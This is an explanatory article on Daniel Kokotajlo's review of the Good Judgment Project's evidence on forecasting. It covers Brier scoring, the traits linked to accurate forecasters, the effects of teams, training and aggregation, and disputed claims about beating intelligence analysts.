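# Daniel Kokotajlo's review of the Good Judgment Project's evidence on good forecasting

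## What did the review examine, and what did it conclude?

The Good Judgment Project (GJP) was a research team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers that won a forecasting tournament a US intelligence agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The team recruited thousands of volunteers, asked them for probabilities on questions about world politics, and scored the accuracy of their answers. Tetlock and Dan Gardner popularized the results in the book *Superforecasting* (2015). In February 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, published a review of this evidence. He wanted to know which people and habits produce accurate predictions, and what AI Impacts should copy.

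The review exists in two forms. The shorter is a reference page, AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019), published on 7 February 2019 and last updated on 17 July 2020. It opens with a ranked list of fifteen practices. The longer is Kokotajlo's (2019) blog post of the same title, which covers the evidence in more detail and expresses doubt more openly. The post is dated 2 July 2019, but this is almost certainly 7 February with the day and month swapped, because the AI Impacts (2019) archive lists the post under February. A copy was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, on 15 February 2019, according to Longterm Wiki.

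Kokotajlo drew on *Superforecasting*, the GJP's academic papers, a seminar that Tetlock and Mellers gave, and an interview with one superforecaster (the GJP's name for a volunteer in the top 2% in a given year). He also used Tetlock's older book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), for which Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts and found that they struggled to beat even simple statistical models. But Tetlock had promised the experts anonymity and set up no formal competition, and Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the experts had little reason to perform at their best. The later tournament did give participants a strong reason to do so.

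### The tournament

In 2011 a National Academy of Sciences report called on US intelligence agencies to track the accuracy of their analysts' probabilities. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence community, responded with a contest. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) describes five university-based groups competing to find the best ways of collecting and combining forecasts. (The AI Impacts page gives the number of teams as six, perhaps because it includes the control group.) According to a US government case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, each team sent its probabilities to an independent evaluator every day. By Good Judgment's own account, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, the GJP was so far ahead after two years that IARPA ended the competition and kept only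 the GJP for the remaining two. Comparisons with rival teams therefore rest on those first two years.

IARPA chose the questions and worded them so that nobody could dispute the answers afterwards. One was "Will there be a significant outbreak of H5N1 in China in 2012?" H5N1 is a strain of bird flu, and "significant" meant at least 20 people infected and five casualties. The question opened on 21 February 2012 and was due to close on 30 December, or earlier if the outbreak came. While it was open, forecasters could change their probability as often as they liked. Kokotajlo describes the typical question as looking more than a month but less than a year ahead, though in the first two years questions stayed open for 2 to 418 days, with an average of 109. The superforecaster he interviewed told him that the organisers picked questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, which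 would exclude most questions with a nearly certain answer.

The GJP required volunteers to have at least a bachelor's degree and to take about two hours of psychological and political knowledge tests before starting, so they were not a cross-section of the public. It paid those who answered enough questions $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, regardless of their accuracy. It randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions, such as training or no training, and working alone or in a team. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the GJP collected over a million forecasts on more than 500 events over four years.

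### How the scoring worked

IARPA used the Brier score, which is the squared distance between a forecast and what happened, summed over the possible outcomes. An outcome that occurs counts as 1 and one that does not counts as 0. Lower is better: 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. (Some writers use a version that runs from 0 to 1, with every two-outcome score half as large.)

Take a forecaster who gives a 75% chance that there will be no outbreak, and so 25% that there will be one. If none comes, the score is

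(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125.

If the outbreak does come, the same forecast scores (0 − 0.75)² + (1 − 0.25)² = 1.125, nine times as much, because squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

Over many questions, the score depends on both how often the forecaster is right and how confident they say they are. Someone who says 80% every time and is right 80% of the time scores 0.08 on each success and 1.28 on each failure, for an average of 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.32. More generally, a forecaster who says *p* and is right a share *p* of the time averages 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.130 at 93%. (Kokotajlo's post prints 0.132, a small slip.) If the forecaster who is right 80% of the time claims 95% instead, the average worsens from 0.32 to 0.365, and understating the odds also worsens it. The best strategy is therefore to report what one believes, and statisticians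 call a scoring rule with this property "strictly proper".

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Says 93%, right 93% of the time | 0.130 |
| Doug Lorch, the best superforecaster of year 2 | 0.14 |
| Average participant, years 1 and 2 | 0.30 |
| Says 80%, right 80% of the time | 0.32 |
| Spreads probability evenly over all outcomes | 0.53 |

The last figure is a little above 0.5 because some questions had three or more possible answers. The average of 0.30 comes from 743 volunteers who took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions, excluding the superforecasters in elite teams. On average, these volunteers did about as well as a perfectly calibrated person who is 82% sure of every answer. Raw scores like these are only a rough guide, since easier questions produce better scores.

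The tournament also rewarded teams for moving towards the right answer early, because the evaluators averaged scores over the days a question was open.

### How large was the advantage?

The review's headline figures, taken from *Superforecasting*, are that the GJP beat the official control group by 60% in year 1 and 78% in year 2. Kokotajlo worked out from one of the GJP's papers that "60% better" must mean a Brier score 60% lower. The control forecast was harder to beat than it sounds because it was an average over many people's forecasts, and such averages are usually more accurate than the individual forecasts in them. IARPA had asked teams to beat it by 20% in the first year and 50% in the fourth.

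The 78% figure is better treated as a loose estimate, since several accounts put the margin at around 60%. In 2014, Tetlock and colleagues gave it as 60% over the control group and 40% over the other teams, and in 2019 Mellers and colleagues wrote of "as much as 60%". The government case study gives about 70% after two years. Kokotajlo also noticed a problem within the book. Lorch's score of 0.14 was a little more than 60% better than the control group's, so a pooled forecast that was 78% better should have beaten Lorch by a wide margin. Yet another page seems to say that Lorch beat the GJP's pooled forecast that year. Kokotajlo called this "almost a contradiction" but did not pursue it further.

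Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were also more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead across all four years, according to the book. At the seminar, Tetlock gave different figures, 400 days and about 80, from another kind of analysis, and Kokotajlo found the accompanying graph hard to interpret. He also warned against applying the ratio to other subjects, noting that information about the weather is useful for only days but information about the climate is useful for decades.

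### The fifteen practices

The AI Impacts page ranks its fifteen practices "in rough decreasing order of combined importance and confidence". A practice's rank therefore depends on both how much it seems to matter and how sure Kokotajlo was that it matters at all. An important practice with weak evidence can rank below a less important one with strong evidence, and the page gives no weights that would let a reader separate the two factors.

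Kokotajlo ranks aggregation, the combining of many people's forecasts into one, only tenth. Yet Tetlock and colleagues credited the GJP's statistical methods for combining forecasts with a 35% improvement over plain averaging, compared with roughly 10% each for recruitment, for training, and for teams and markets. An expert had told Kokotajlo that part of this success may have been luck. That could explain the low ranking, though Kokotajlo does not give it as a reason.

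The table keeps Kokotajlo's rank numbers but, unlike his page, groups the practices by the main kind of support for each.

| Main support | Rank and practice | What it means here |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized experiment | 4. Collaboration on teams | Sharing news and arguing over reasons |
| | 7. One-hour training module | Lessons on probability, base rates and biases |
| Correlation | 1. Past performance in the same broad domain | A good record on similar questions |
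| | 2. More predictions on the same question | Revising a forecast while the question is open |
| | 3. Deliberation time | Time spent on a question before answering |
| | 5. Intelligence | Mainly a test of pattern recognition |
| | 6. Domain expertise | Scores on tests of political knowledge |
| | 8. "Cognitive reflection" scores | Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer |
| | 9. "Active open-mindedness" | Weighing evidence against one's own beliefs |
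| | 12. The "outside view" | Starting from the record of similar cases |
| Comparison of formulas | 10. Aggregation | Combining many people's forecasts |
| Tetlock's interviews and advice | 11. Precise probabilities | Saying 67% rather than "probably" |
| | 13. "Fermi-izing" | Breaking a question into smaller ones |
| | 14. "Bayesian reasoning" | Changing a probability in proportion to the evidence |
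| | 15. Practice | Making forecasts and scoring them |

Only the two experimental entries come close to showing cause and effect. The GJP randomly chose who received training and who joined a team, so a difference in accuracy between the groups is hard to attribute to the kind of people in them.

Correlations are a weaker basis for advice on how to forecast. Volunteers who deliberated longer scored better, but they may also have been more motivated or better informed, and a careless forecaster might gain little from just spending more time on each question. Kokotajlo began his discussion by distinguishing two uses of the data, deciding whose predictions to believe and making one's own. The problem with correlations hardly matters for the first use. Past performance, which tops the list, helps in deciding whom to believe but is no help as advice. Ranks 5 and 8 are partly the same finding,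 because Mellers and colleagues counted the cognitive reflection test among their measures of intelligence.

Kokotajlo admitted that he found it hard to tell how much of the forecasting advice came from data analysis and how much was Tetlock's own synthesis of conversations with superforecasters. For example, according to *Superforecasting*, the strongest predictor of becoming a superforecaster is "perpetual beta", a commitment to updating one's beliefs and improving oneself, which is roughly three times as powerful a predictor as intelligence. Kokotajlo could not find the data behind this claim or a definition of perpetual beta that would let anyone measure it. He wrote to Tetlock but had not received an answer when the post appeared. Some of the advice, such as using precise probabilities, also has some statistical support from tests in which researchers rounded people's forecasts and scored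 them again.

### The recipe

Both forms of the review summarize Tetlock's description of how superforecasters work in five steps, which depend on the distinction between the outside view and the inside view. To take the outside view, in its original sense, a forecaster sets aside the details of the case and looks at how often such things have happened in similar cases. That frequency is the base rate, and predicting from it is known as reference class forecasting. To take the inside view, the forecaster reasons from the particulars, such as who is involved, what they want, and what has just changed. Kokotajlo's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) traces the original meaning of "outside view" to a paper that recommended looking at "the statistics of a class of cases" similar in relevant respects to the present one.

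1. Break the question into parts if the parts are easier to answer rigorously. This is the "Fermi-izing" of the list, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was known for such estimates.
2. Take the outside view on the parts, and on the whole question if possible. Then adjust with the inside view, cautiously.
3. Look for other perspectives, both on the parts and on how to divide the question. Other people can supply them, or the forecaster can invent them.
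4. Repeat the first three steps until further effort stops paying.
5. Base the final number on a combination of models, reference classes and expert opinions.

The GJP never tested this sequence as a whole, but its training module contained some of the same instructions. Trainees learned to consider several reference classes before turning to the details of the event, and to average multiple estimates.

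This example applies the steps to the bird flu question, with invented numbers. A forecaster first looks up how many of the past ten years had an outbreak of the required size in China. If two did, the base rate is 20%. The question opened in late February, when part of the winter had already passed, so the forecaster might lower the estimate to 17%. The forecaster then makes a second estimate by splitting the question in two. If there is a 25% chance that at least 20 people catch the virus and, if they do, a 60% chance that five or more of them become casualties, the combined chance is 15%. A teammate who follows Chinese public health news thinks both estimates are too high and says 10%. The average of the three is 14%. If a cluster of new cases appears in April, the forecaster repeats the steps.

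## What distinguished accurate forecasters, and what did teams and pooling add?

Most of the correlations behind Kokotajlo's list come from one 2015 paper, in which Mellers and colleagues followed 743 forecasters over two years and 199 questions. The volunteers chose which questions to answer, so someone could earn a good raw Brier score by picking easy ones. The researchers therefore standardized the scores, comparing each forecaster only with others who had answered the same question. Lower standardized scores are better, so a negative correlation means that a characteristic went with greater accuracy.

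Some scholars had attributed success in political forecasting to luck. To test this, the researchers picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, when people had attempted about 15 each, and tracked both groups over the remaining questions. The gap between them averaged more than half a standard deviation and lasted for the full two years. Kokotajlo adds from *Superforecasting* that the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65, and that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from year to year. Only about 2% would have kept it if the rankings were pure luck.

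Some of that persistence probably came from circumstances, since most people who were on a team in year 1 stayed on one in year 2, and the GJP moved its superforecasters into elite teams. But Kokotajlo suspected a bias in the other direction, because volunteers have children, fall ill or change jobs and stop reading the news for a month, which should make their results noisier than those of full-time staff.

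### Which characteristics went with accuracy?

| Characteristic | How the researchers measured it | Correlation with standardized Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Belief updating | Forecasts per question | −0.49 |
| Teamwork | Assignment to a team | −0.30 |
| Deliberation | Time spent viewing a question before forecasting | −0.30 |
| Intelligence | Raven's matrices, a test of pattern recognition | −0.23 |
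| Political knowledge | A true-or-false test each year | −0.18 and −0.20 |
| Training | Assignment to a lesson on probability | −0.17 |
| Cognitive reflection | Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | −0.15 |
| Active open-mindedness | Seven self-rated statements | −0.10 |
| Questions attempted | Number over two years | 0.07 (not significant) |

Squaring a characteristic's correlation with accuracy gives the share of the variation in accuracy associated with it. That share is 24% for belief updating, about 5% for Raven's matrices, and only 1% for active open-mindedness. Tetlock's older work had found that "foxes", experts who know many small things, were more accurate than "hedgehogs", who know one big thing. In the tournament, people's answers to a single question about which they were did not significantly predict their accuracy.

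The figures for intelligence probably understate its importance in the wider population. The volunteers averaged 2.10 out of 3 on the original cognitive reflection test, about the same as students at MIT, and a correlation shrinks when nearly everyone in the sample scores high. Kokotajlo credits this point to Carl Shulman. It applies even more to numeracy, where between 86% and 93% of the volunteers got each of the three questions right. But intelligence mattered less as the tournament went on. The correlation for Raven's matrices fell from −0.22 on the first 50 questions to −0.10 on the last 50, perhaps because practice partly made up for differences in ability.

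The figure for deliberation is harder to interpret. Mellers and colleagues give the average time as 3.60 minutes in their text, but their table lists the same 3.6 in seconds, with a range of 2 to 4. They had also converted the times to logarithms, so 3.6 may not be a time. The measure also covers only time with the question on screen. The superforecaster Kokotajlo interviewed spent perhaps fifteen minutes a day entering predictions and several hours reading news and listening to podcasts.

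The researchers also measured how well the characteristics together predict accuracy, using multiple correlation, which is the correlation between people's actual scores and the best weighted mix of several predictors. It was 0.31 for traits that the GJP could test in advance (intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness), 0.34 for working conditions (training and teams), 0.54 for behaviour during the tournament (updating and deliberation), and 0.64 for everything combined. Mellers and colleagues note that these figures would have been smaller if they had fitted the weights on one set of data and tested them on another.

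Kokotajlo had good reason to put past performance first. One year's results predicted the next year's with a correlation of 0.65, about as well as all seven variables together accounted for scores in the data used to fit them.

### Does frequent updating deserve second place?

Making more predictions on the same question is second in Kokotajlo's ranking and has by far the largest correlation in the table. But a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that people who update their predictions benefit from news that came out after the question opened, such as a new opinion poll.

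Suppose two people both initially give a 20% chance of an event that never happens. One leaves the forecast alone and scores 0.08. The other cuts it to 5% halfway through, when the news makes the event look unlikely, and averages 0.0425, about half the first person's score.

Mellers and colleagues tested this in their 2015 paper by refitting their statistical model using only each person's first forecast on a question. The effect of updating disappeared, while the other associations remained strong. When they used only last forecasts, the effect of updating grew. Frequent updaters were therefore no better at the outset than other people with similar intelligence, knowledge, training and so on, and gained their advantage by keeping their forecasts current.

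The high rank of update frequency is right for anyone who must maintain a forecast for months. They should revise it, which most volunteers hardly did, averaging 1.58 forecasts per question. But the rank is misleading for someone choosing between two experts who will each give one answer, because how often the experts revise is little help in making that choice.

Old forecasts were a problem in the tournament. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, found that forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of a question's life were right only about 70% of the time, against about 90% in the last fifth. They blamed a lack of updating. However, forecasters who claimed certainty that early and were wrong about three times in ten were also overconfident to begin with.

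*Superforecasting* rates "perpetual beta", which includes a commitment to self-improvement, as three times as powerful a predictor as intelligence. The closest measure in these data is belief updating. Its correlation with accuracy is about twice that of Raven's matrices, and it accounts for between four and five times as much of the variation, so the published correlations don't produce the book's ratio in any obvious way. The 2015 paper did not measure commitment to self-improvement, so readers can't check whether perpetual beta predicts accuracy any better than updating alone.

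### How precise should a probability be?

Kokotajlo's post originally reported that superforecasters lost accuracy when researchers rounded their forecasts to the nearest 0.05, but he later added a correction saying the figure should probably be 0.10. His source, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), rounded 888,328 GJP forecasts to the midpoints of wider and wider bins and rescored them.

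With seven equal bins, roughly the number of verbal categories that US intelligence guidelines allow, the median loss was 10.2% for superforecasters and 1.2% for all forecasters. With two bins, equivalent to "likely" and "unlikely", the losses were 142% and 22%. The average superforecaster could use about 11 bins, which fits steps of 0.10 (11 values from 0 to 1) much better than steps of 0.05 (21 values).

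Superforecasters may still lose some accuracy by rounding 67% to 65%. A second forum commenter replied to the correction that a loss too small to reach statistical significance is still a loss, and that rounding an informative number must lose some information. Friedman and colleagues' method cannot rule this out, because they stopped counting bins at the first point where the loss was no longer significant, a choice they describe as deliberately conservative. Precision also matters more at the ends of the scale, where rounding 0.4% to zero treats a small risk as impossible, than in the middle, where rounding 50.4% to 50% is harmless. With seven bins, superforecasters' median loss was 32% on forecasts below 15% or above 85%, and 1% on forecasts near even odds.

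### What did teams add?

The evidence on teams is stronger because the GJP assigned people to them at random. In year 1, some forecasters worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, and some joined teams of up to 25 who shared news and argued on a website. The GJP also taught team members how to criticize constructively and explain their reasoning, so the experiment tested the combined effect of collaboration and this instruction. In year 2, the GJP dropped the second condition and limited teams to 15 people.

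In year 1, team members were the most accurate, followed by forecasters who saw the crowd's forecasts, then those who worked alone. Team members were again the most accurate in year 2. The average Brier scores below cover questions that stayed open for at least a month. Except for the superforecasters, the forecasters included had no probability training.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
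|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, alone but seeing the crowd | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Year 1, team | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Year 2, alone | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2, team | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Year 2, superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In year 1, the untrained teams had almost no lead over people working alone in the first week, but by the last week their error was 29% lower. In year 2, the lead grew from 17% to 38%. We would expect this pattern if teams help mainly because their members find and share news.

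Teams also updated slightly more often, which raises the same objection as before. Mellers and colleagues therefore controlled for the date of each person's first forecast and the number of forecasts per question, and the team effect remained significant in both years. *Superforecasting* puts the average advantage of teams over individuals at 23%.

Working in a team did not protect people from surprises. One question was whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began near the base rate of 20% and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which settled the question as a yes. Trained teams averaged 1.44 on this question and untrained individuals 1.31, roughly the scores for constant forecasts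 of 15% and 19%. The teams scored worse because they had lowered their estimates further, which was usually the right thing to do.

The GJP chose its elite teams by performance, putting the 60 best forecasters of year 1 into five teams of twelve. They averaged 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6 on regular teams, and beat every other group by a wide margin. Mellers and colleagues compared the effect of pooling this talent to a "steroid injection". But the GJP did not keep a random half of the 60 off the elite teams as a control group, so nobody can say how much of these superforecasters' success in year 2 came from working together and how much from ability they already had.

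### How does pooling work, and should the result be more extreme?

The team scores above are for individuals. The GJP's official entries combined many people's forecasts into one. The average volunteer was on the right side of 50% on 75% of days. For the GJP's best pooled forecasts, the figure was 86.2%, according to Tetlock and colleagues.

The winning formula gave more weight to people with good records who updated often, and less weight to old forecasts. It then extremized the result, moving it closer to 0 or 1. One way to do this is to turn the probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), raise the odds to some power, and convert back. For example, a pooled forecast of 0.70 has odds of 7 to 3. Squaring them gives 49 to 9, or a probability of 49/58, about 0.845.

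If two forecasters start from even odds and each moves to 70% after finding a different piece of evidence, someone who knew both pieces would multiply the odds and arrive at 84.5%. A plain average stays at 70%, which reflects only half the evidence. But if both forecasters had read the same article, 70% would already be right. How far to extremize the average (push it toward 0% or 100%) therefore depends on how much evidence the forecasters share, and Kokotajlo notes that the GJP adjusted the amount to the diversity and sophistication of the pool.

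The right adjustment also depends on the base rate. Suppose the base rate is 20% and two people with separate evidence each raise their estimate to 30%. Combining their evidence properly gives about 42%. Squaring the odds gives about 16%, which is worse than leaving the estimate at 30%, because the formula treats any estimate below 50% as evidence against the event.

Extremizing can also look successful when it is harmful. If 0.90 is already the correct probability, a forecaster who moves to 0.95 gets a better score nine times in ten (0.005 instead of 0.02) and a worse score the tenth time (1.805 instead of 1.62). The expected score worsens from 0.180 to 0.185. Over 100 such independent questions, about as many as in one season of the tournament, the adjustment would still improve the forecaster's average score roughly one time in five.

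Kokotajlo writes in his footnotes that an expert he interviewed told him newer data suggested the success of extremizing in the tournament had been a fluke. People have since repeated this elsewhere, but it is hearsay, because Kokotajlo named neither the expert nor the data. The arithmetic does show how such a fluke could happen.

Later work offers only indirect evidence on this question. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, both of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, write that aggregation algorithms have generally not improved superforecasters' accuracy significantly. That fits the theory, because an algorithm has less to add when teammates have already shared their evidence. Atanasov (2023) reports more recent research in which the skill of the people in a crowd may have mattered more than the method of combining their forecasts. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) finds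 that small, select crowds do well both in prediction markets, where people trade on outcomes, and in polls that ask for probabilities. These results are a reason to focus on finding good forecasters first, but they do not settle whether extremizing helped the GJP's much larger and more mixed pool.

Doug Lorch seems to have beaten the GJP's pooled forecast in year 2, but this is hard to reconcile with the claim that the pool did 78% better than the control group. Lorch scored 0.14 (lower is better), about 60% better than the control group, which puts the control group near 0.35. A pooled forecast 78% better than the control group would have scored about 0.08, well ahead of Lorch. If the pool's margin was nearer 60%, as other accounts report, it would also have scored about 0.14, and Lorch could have finished just ahead. Or the two percentages may come from different questions or ways of averaging.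 Either way, the 78% figure and Lorch's victory should not be reported together without explanation.

### Did the GJP beat intelligence analysts?

Kokotajlo also quotes Tetlock's statement that the GJP beat a prediction market inside the US intelligence community by 25 or 30 percent, even though its traders were professionals with access to classified information. Many people have since retold this as the different claim that superforecasters beat analysts by 30%.

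The main evidence is a 2015 study in which Seth Goldstein, the IARPA programme manager, and colleagues compared the agencies' market with the GJP's forecasts on 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler put the lead of the GJP's best method at 34.7%. That method pooled regular forecasters with superforecasters, and they acknowledge that no data compare superforecasters alone with the agencies' market.

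In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review for the research consultancy Arb, Leech and Yagudin (2022) argue that much of the lead may have come from the formula. The GJP's own prediction market did only about as well as the agencies' market, and a plain average of the GJP's forecasts did notably worse. The large lead appears only when the GJP's weighted and extremized poll is compared with the agencies' market, which seems to have had little trading. Nobody applied the same formula to the analysts' forecasts. Goldstein and colleagues also picked the best GJP method after seeing the results, which tends to overstate the winner's accuracy, though they replied that several other methods came within 2% of it.

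It is also unclear how well the market represented expert opinion. A commenter on the review pointed out that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been guessing the price of the rouble. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, concluded that the market was more accurate than the agencies' ordinary written reports. But the reports used phrases such as "likely", so five analysts had to read them and translate the phrases into probabilities. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, disputed the conclusion. According to Leech and Yagudin, he showed that the analysts who were poor forecasters also extracted poor forecasts from the reports, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five.

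A fair test would give a crowd of experts and a crowd of skilled generalists the same questions and combine their answers in the same way. Leech and Yagudin found only one such study, which was unpublished, and the generalists won by about 3%.

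## Did training work, and were base rates the reason?

The GJP's training was meant to improve individual forecasters, with or without teammates. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports all four years of results from the randomized experiment on training.

### What did the training teach?

The training took less than an hour, and its content changed from year to year. In year 1, each trainee took one of two modules. Probability training covered base rates and "comparison classes" (the GJP's name for reference classes), averaging several estimates, statistical models, historical trends and common biases. Scenario training was closer to what intelligence analysts already learned. It taught people to make their probabilities add up to 100%, question their assumptions, identify the main causes, and imagine best and worst cases. The GJP combined the two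 modules in year 2.

The year 2 version included a worked example on whether the House of Saud would still rule Saudi Arabia on 1 March 2013. A forecaster who knows nothing about the country might say 50%, but 90% is a better starting point because autocratic regimes that have lasted more than 50 years survive another year perhaps 90% of the time. The forecaster then learns that the king is ill. If the king has a 25% chance of dying before the deadline, and the regime has a 20% chance of collapsing if he dies and a 10% chance if he lives, the overall chance of collapse is 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 12.5%. The estimate for survival falls only slightly, from 90% to 87.5%.

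In year 3 the GJP revised the lessons after observing its best forecasters, and summarized them as CHAMPS KNOW. The first six letters are about reasoning with probabilities: comparison classes, hunting for information, adjusting forecasts, mathematical models, post-mortems (reviews of past forecasts), and selecting the right questions. The other four are about politics: knowing the power players, the norms of institutions, other perspectives, and wildcards such as accidents. The year 4 lessons were almost the same, but S now meant selecting the right amount of effort for each question.

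### How much did it help?

The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Year | Training | Trained | Untrained | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probability | 0.38 (119 people) | 0.42 (152 people) | 10% |
| 1 | Scenario | 0.38 (113 people) | 0.42 (152 people) | 11% |
| 2 | Combined | 0.34 (205 people) | 0.39 (194 people) | 12% |
| 3 | CHAMPS KNOW | 0.32 (97 people) | 0.34 (116 people) | 6% |
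| 4 | CHAMPS KNOW | 0.35 (102 people) | 0.38 (131 people) | 7% |

Kokotajlo quotes a range of "6 to 11%" from the paper's abstract, which leaves out the 12% of year 2. All the differences were statistically significant, though those in years 3 and 4 only moderately so. The paper's text swaps the two groups' figures for year 4, which makes the untrained forecasters look better, but its table is correct. Training produced a good improvement for an hour's reading. For scale, a perfectly calibrated person who is 70% sure of every answer scores 0.42, and one who is about 75% sure scores 0.38.

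The abstract attributes the gains of all four years to CHAMPS KNOW, but the GJP used that version of the training only in the last two, when the gains were smallest. The added material didn't necessarily do harm, since the questions differed each year, and people from rival teams, who may have had less to learn, joined the pool in year 3.

Dropout can't explain much of the effect of training, though it may have skewed Chang and colleagues' comparison. They counted only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year, and in year 1 that left noticeably fewer trained than untrained forecasters. If training put off the less committed volunteers, those who remained would have looked better even if they had learned nothing. But in their 2014 paper Mellers and colleagues analysed nearly all of the 1,593 people who gave probabilities in year 1, including those on teams, and still found a clear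 benefit.

### How long did the effect last?

Kokotajlo's post describes the effect as "lasting", and his summary page says it persisted for at least a year. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues explain in *Small steps to accuracy* (2020) that trainees who returned for another season were put in a training condition again and had to complete the training before they could take part. They could also reread the material whenever they liked. The lasting effect therefore does not show that one hour of training improved people's forecasts for several years.

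In the experiment, training at the start of a season still helped at the end of it, about nine months later. Chang and colleagues found that trained forecasters were ahead of untrained ones at both the beginning and the end of every season. Nobody tested how long the benefit would have lasted if the training had not been repeated.

The second season offers weak evidence against a lasting effect from scenario training. The GJP dropped the separate scenario condition after year 1 and reassigned its members at random, so some forecasters in the second year's untrained group had already taken the training. If the training's effect had lasted, the returning untrained forecasters should have done slightly better than the new ones, but both groups scored 0.39. The paper does not report how many of the 148 returning forecasters had taken the training, so the average could hide a small lasting effect.

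Experience from an earlier season did not improve scores by itself. In year 3, untrained veterans did slightly worse than untrained newcomers, 0.36 against 0.33. This suggests that practice, the last item on Kokotajlo's list, may not help if it only means taking part for longer. Tetlock recommends more than that, telling people to score their forecasts and learn from their errors.

### How did training improve accuracy?

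Training might have worked simply by making people take the task more seriously. Trained and untrained forecasters made similar numbers of forecasts in total, but the trained ones made more per question:

| Year | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (probability training) | 1.58 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 4.27 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 3.11 | 2.53 |

The average of 4.27 forecasts per question is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Trained forecasters in year 3 made an average of 113 forecasts each, and everyone in the sample attempted at least 31 questions, so they could not have averaged more than about 3.6 forecasts per question. Unless the 4.27 and 113 figures cover different people or count forecasts differently, one of them is wrong.

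Frequent updaters benefit from later news, so some of the gain from training could have come from updating rather than better judgment. Chang and colleagues tested this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. In year 1, extra forecasts per question accounted for 0.02 of the 0.12 difference in standardized Brier scores. In year 3 they accounted for 0.02 of 0.09, a result on the edge of significance. There was no significant effect of this kind in years 2 and 4. (The paper's discussion says the pattern held in three of the four years, but its results show two.)

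Most of the benefit therefore came from something else. Trained forecasters were still significantly more accurate in every year when Chang and colleagues controlled for forecasts per question, cognitive ability and motivation. Mellers and colleagues found the same for the first two years after controlling for the number of forecasts and the date of the first one. Kokotajlo was right to conclude that training had a direct effect as well as an indirect one.

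Some of the direct effect was visible in the first week of a question. Among people working alone in year 1, those with probability training scored 0.40 that week, against 0.44 for those without. By the last week the gap had halved, to 0.29 against 0.31. The advantage of working in a team, by contrast, grew as news came in. The larger early gap suggests that training improved people's starting estimates.

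Atanasov and colleagues add evidence from the size of people's revisions. In their sample of 515 forecasters, the average revision was 20 percentage points, and people who made smaller revisions were more accurate. Smaller revisions were associated mainly with accurate first forecasts, presumably because someone who starts near the right answer has less to correct. Training was not designed to change the size of revisions, but it made them smaller, and this accounted for part of its effect on accuracy. The researchers wrote in Scientific American that trainees updated in "more frequent, smaller steps".

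Starting from a base rate would produce this pattern. If such events happen 20% of the time, a forecaster who starts at 20% will usually need to revise less than one who starts at 50%. But other parts of the training could produce it too. Mellers and colleagues found that training reduced overconfidence, and less extreme first forecasts also need less correction.

### Did comparison classes make the difference?

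The GJP never randomly assigned people to learn about base rates alone. The closest comparison is from Year 1, when probability training covered base rates and scenario training focused on other things. In Chang and colleagues' sample, the two worked equally well. In Mellers and colleagues' larger sample, probability training was significantly better, but scenario training still beat no training. So the lessons on base rates may have added something, but people also improved without them. The comparison is imperfect because probability training differed in several other ways, and scenario training included a warning against predicting too much change, which may have pushed people towards base rates anyway.

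Kokotajlo relied instead on data from year 4, when the GJP asked trained forecasters to tick which of the ten principles they had used in explaining a forecast. They could tick several, and ticked at least one for 69% of their explanations.

| Principle ticked | Explanations | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 580 | 0.17 |
| Mathematical and statistical models | 453 | 0.26 |
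| Select the right level of effort | 330 | 0.26 |
| Know the power players | 1,506 | 0.36 |
| Hunt for the right information | 2,992 | 0.38 |
| Wildcards | 400 | 0.40 |
| Adjust and update | 1,239 | 0.44 |
| Norms and protocols of institutions | 847 | 0.44 |
| Other perspectives | 531 | 0.63 |
| Post-mortem analysis | 88 | 1.04 |
| None | 2,087 | 0.37 |
| Untrained forecasters' explanations | 6,622 | 0.49 |

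Comparison classes have by far the best score, and they were the only principle significantly associated with greater accuracy when Chang and colleagues considered all ten principles together. The superforecaster Kokotajlo interviewed also thought reference class forecasting was perhaps the most important part of the training.

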